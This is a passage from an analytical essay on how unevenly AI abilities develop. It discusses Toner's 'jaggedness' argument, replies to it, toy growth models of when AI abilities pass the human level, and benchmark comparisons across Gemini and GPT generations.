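Toner gave her talk to an audience that mostly expected very powerful AI soon, and many people she spoke to thought jaggedness would be temporary. One version of this belief is the expectation of a "drop-in remote worker", an AI that could take over any job done at a computer without the employer changing anything. Another appears in a well-known chart by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which labels GPT-2 a preschooler and GPT-4 a smart high-school student and continues the line to an automated AI researcher. The chart puts every ability on one scale, so it can't show that a model is expert at some tasks and very poor at others.

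Toner thinks AI may keep improving and still be bad at important things. She compares the process to hot and cold fluid mixing in a box. The temperature eventually evens out, but for a long time the box is full of hot and cold swirls, and anyone inside would care more about the swirls than the final temperature. She therefore wants people to ask which abilities will arrive first and how long the others will take.

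If AI's abilities arrive together, people who want AI to help with biodefence or AI safety can wait for better models. If they don't, those uses could be among the last to work, so someone has to work on advancing them now. Teams of people and AI would also stay useful for longer, because people could cover the AI's weak spots.

Her claim is modest, since she accepts that AI could eventually exceed people at most or all things, and that uneven AI could be highly disruptive before then. Some of her examples are long out of date, such as the 2024 models that struggled to count how often two lines cross. Her explanation has held up better, because it predicts slow progress on tasks that are hard to score, which is roughly where Fable 5.2 fell short in Mollick's tests.

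The most important reply is that AI will soon do AI research and can then fix its own weaknesses. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, made a similar argument after the Riemann proof. According to Mint, he thinks intelligence is no longer the main obstacle to AI surpassing people across fields, and that the remaining problems are specialised knowledge, infrastructure and experimentation. He expects that AI research itself can be automated.

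The reply works for any measurable weakness but less well for judgment, since an automated researcher has to recognise a good summer plan or a worthwhile question before it can train another model to produce one. If it lacks that judgment, it will have to rely on people, who are slow. Wang's remaining obstacles also overlap with Toner's. Physical experiments take time, and specialised knowledge is often the kind her colleague has about the web portals.

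A different reply is that automation is already spreading broadly. Researchers at MIT asked whether it arrives in sudden waves at particular tasks or as a tide that rises nearly everywhere. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reported that they had found a tide. The essay *Rising Tides* accuses him of taking the most optimistic reading, because the MIT paper also says that near-perfect performance on most text tasks may still be years away. Both descriptions can be true. Even if success rates rise by a similar amount everywhere, the practical effect is uneven, because tasks that tolerate mistakes become automatable long before those that don't.

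### Could AI ever be merely human-level?

The first machine to match people at every task would be superhuman at many of them, as AI Impacts noted, so some people think that AI will never be merely human-level. A small model makes the reasoning clear. Let the human level be 1 on every ability, and suppose an AI has three abilities at 0.25, 1 and 8. If each doubles every year, ability *i* after *t* years is

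*a*ᵢ(*t*) = *a*ᵢ(0) × 2^*t*

After two years, the three abilities are at 1, 4 and 32 times the human level, so the weakest has just reached it. The strongest was also 32 times the weakest at the start. All three grow at the same rate, so the ratios between them never change and the AI's pattern of abilities never resembles a person's.

The conclusion depends on the growth rates and on whether abilities have a ceiling:

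| Assumption | Time until the weakest reaches 1 | The three abilities then |
|---|---|---|
| All double every year | 2 years | 1, 4, 32 |
| The same, but the second can't exceed 2 or the third 10 | 2 years | 1, 2, 10 |
| The weakest doubles every six months, the others every year | 1 year | 1, 2, 16 |
| The weakest doubles every four years, the others every year | 8 years | 1, 256, 2,048 |
| Developers put all their effort into the weakest | 8 months | 1, 1, 8 |

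Some tasks have a performance ceiling near the human level. People can already play noughts and crosses perfectly, and a machine can't transcribe a clear recording much more accurately than a careful typist. On such tasks, AI and people end up at about the same level and stay there. Proving theorems, however, has no obvious ceiling near the human level.

The last row assumes that developers can produce three doublings a year in total and apply them to any ability they like. Two doublings bring the weakest ability up to 1 in eight months, while the others stay the same. Effort is harder to move in practice, since a team that is good at training on mathematics may not know how to train judgment. But companies do direct money at known weaknesses, which the equal-growth model leaves out.

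Faster growth in the weakest ability doesn't necessarily produce a human pattern, though. In the third row, the weakest ability catches up with the strongest after five years, when both are at 256 times the human level. If developers put all their effort into whichever ability lags, they could bring all three to 8 times the human level after two years and eight months. Since developers rarely want to make a model worse at something, an ability that is already far above ours will stay there. The argument is therefore right in the strict sense, because AI already exceeds people at recall and calculation and so will never have a profile that is human throughout.

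The numbers themselves are less trustworthy. "32 times human judgment" has no clear meaning, unlike "twice as fast". *General capability* explains that doubling a benchmark score seldom means doubling the ability behind it, because zero on a test rarely means complete inability and 100% rarely means mastery. A different scale could turn 32 into 5 or 1,000. But the scale doesn't affect the order in which abilities pass the human level, or the dates when they do. In the original example, the strongest ability passed the human level three years before the start and the weakest passes it two years after, so they are five years apart on any scale.

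"Human level" is also a range. If professionals at some task range in ability from 0.5 to 4, an AI whose ability doubles every year takes three years to cross that range. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* lists machine translation, automatic driving, chess and Go among the cases of slow progress. An AI could therefore spend years at an ordinary human level in its weakest ability.

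That would matter for any work in which the weakest ability can't be skipped. Suppose choosing questions and judging results takes 20% of the time in a research project, and everything else takes 80%. An AI that is 32 times as fast as a person at everything else, but no faster at the choosing and judging, finishes the project only 4.4 times as fast:

1 / (0.2 + 0.8/32) ≈ 4.4

Even if the AI did the rest of the work instantly, the project would go only 5 times faster. If the AI's choices are also no better than an average scientist's, the project will be quick but its quality may be average. In that sense, an AI with very superhuman abilities could still do only human-level work.

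### What has happened across generations

These views lead to different predictions about successive models. If the differences last, the same abilities should lag in every generation, except where developers trained for them specifically. If AI is converging on the human pattern, the weakest abilities should gain the most, even on tasks developers didn't target. Under the equal-growth model, weak abilities should improve, but the ratio between them and the strong ones should stay the same.

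Galatzer-Levy and colleagues have come closest to measuring how well AI's pattern of abilities matches ours. They wrote nine new tests, some much harder than tests made for people, and gave them to six versions of Google's Gemini. They presented one set of puzzles about balancing scales in both words and pictures, with the same underlying mathematics.

| Test (% correct) | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
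|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 95.7 | 97.8 | 99.5 |
| Reversing a string of digits | 38.9 | 88.9 | 100 |
| Balance puzzles in words | 46.2 | 89.7 | 97.4 |
| Balance puzzles in pictures | 30.8 | 69.2 | 97.4 |
| Completing a visual pattern | 28.9 | 62.2 | 80.0 |
| Spotting what is missing from a picture | 53.1 | 63.3 | 79.6 |
| Gap between best and worst of all nine tests | 66.8 | 37.8 | 20.4 |

Galatzer-Levy and colleagues emphasise how uneven the progress was, and suggest that the models' basic design favours language over vision. Their latest results don't support this very well. The gap between the two versions of the balance puzzles was 33 points in Gemini 1.5 Pro, but it had vanished by Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two lowest scores are still on visual tests, which fits a persistent weakness, but both have improved a lot.

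The narrowing from 66.8 points to 20.4 is weaker evidence for convergence than it looks, because no score can exceed 100%. Gemini 3.1 Pro got everything right on all four memory tests, which included strings of up to 1,600 items, so those tests can't measure its further progress. Comparing odds, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones, reduces this problem. The oldest model's odds were 54 times as high on vocabulary as on its weakest test. The newest model's were 47 times as high, which is only slightly lower, and one more wrong answer on vocabulary would have halved that figure. The tests also have no human scores for comparison, so they can show that a model's results are becoming more even, but not more human.

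The ten-ability scores, which do have a human reference, became more uneven instead. Between GPT-4 and GPT-5, the gap between the best and worst ability grew from 8 points to 10, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, grew from 2.7 to 3.1. Two models aren't enough to establish a trend here either.

Krakauer's results suggest that models are becoming more specialised. On four benchmarks, the share of the common factor fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 80% for the next group and 64% for the group after that. He links the fall to the arrival of models trained to reason at length. But the last group has only four models, and he warns that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Also, when most models score near the top of a test, the remaining differences between them are largely noise, which lowers the correlations even without specialisation.

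A better study would track several companies' models over several generations, using tests that ordinary adults have also taken and that the best models can't yet get perfect scores on. It would need physical tasks to test Moravec's paradox, and tasks that developers had not trained for to help tell whether we are in Epoch AI's deep world or its contingent one. Keeping the tests hard enough would be difficult. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues expect their current set to be too easy to detect changes in future models.
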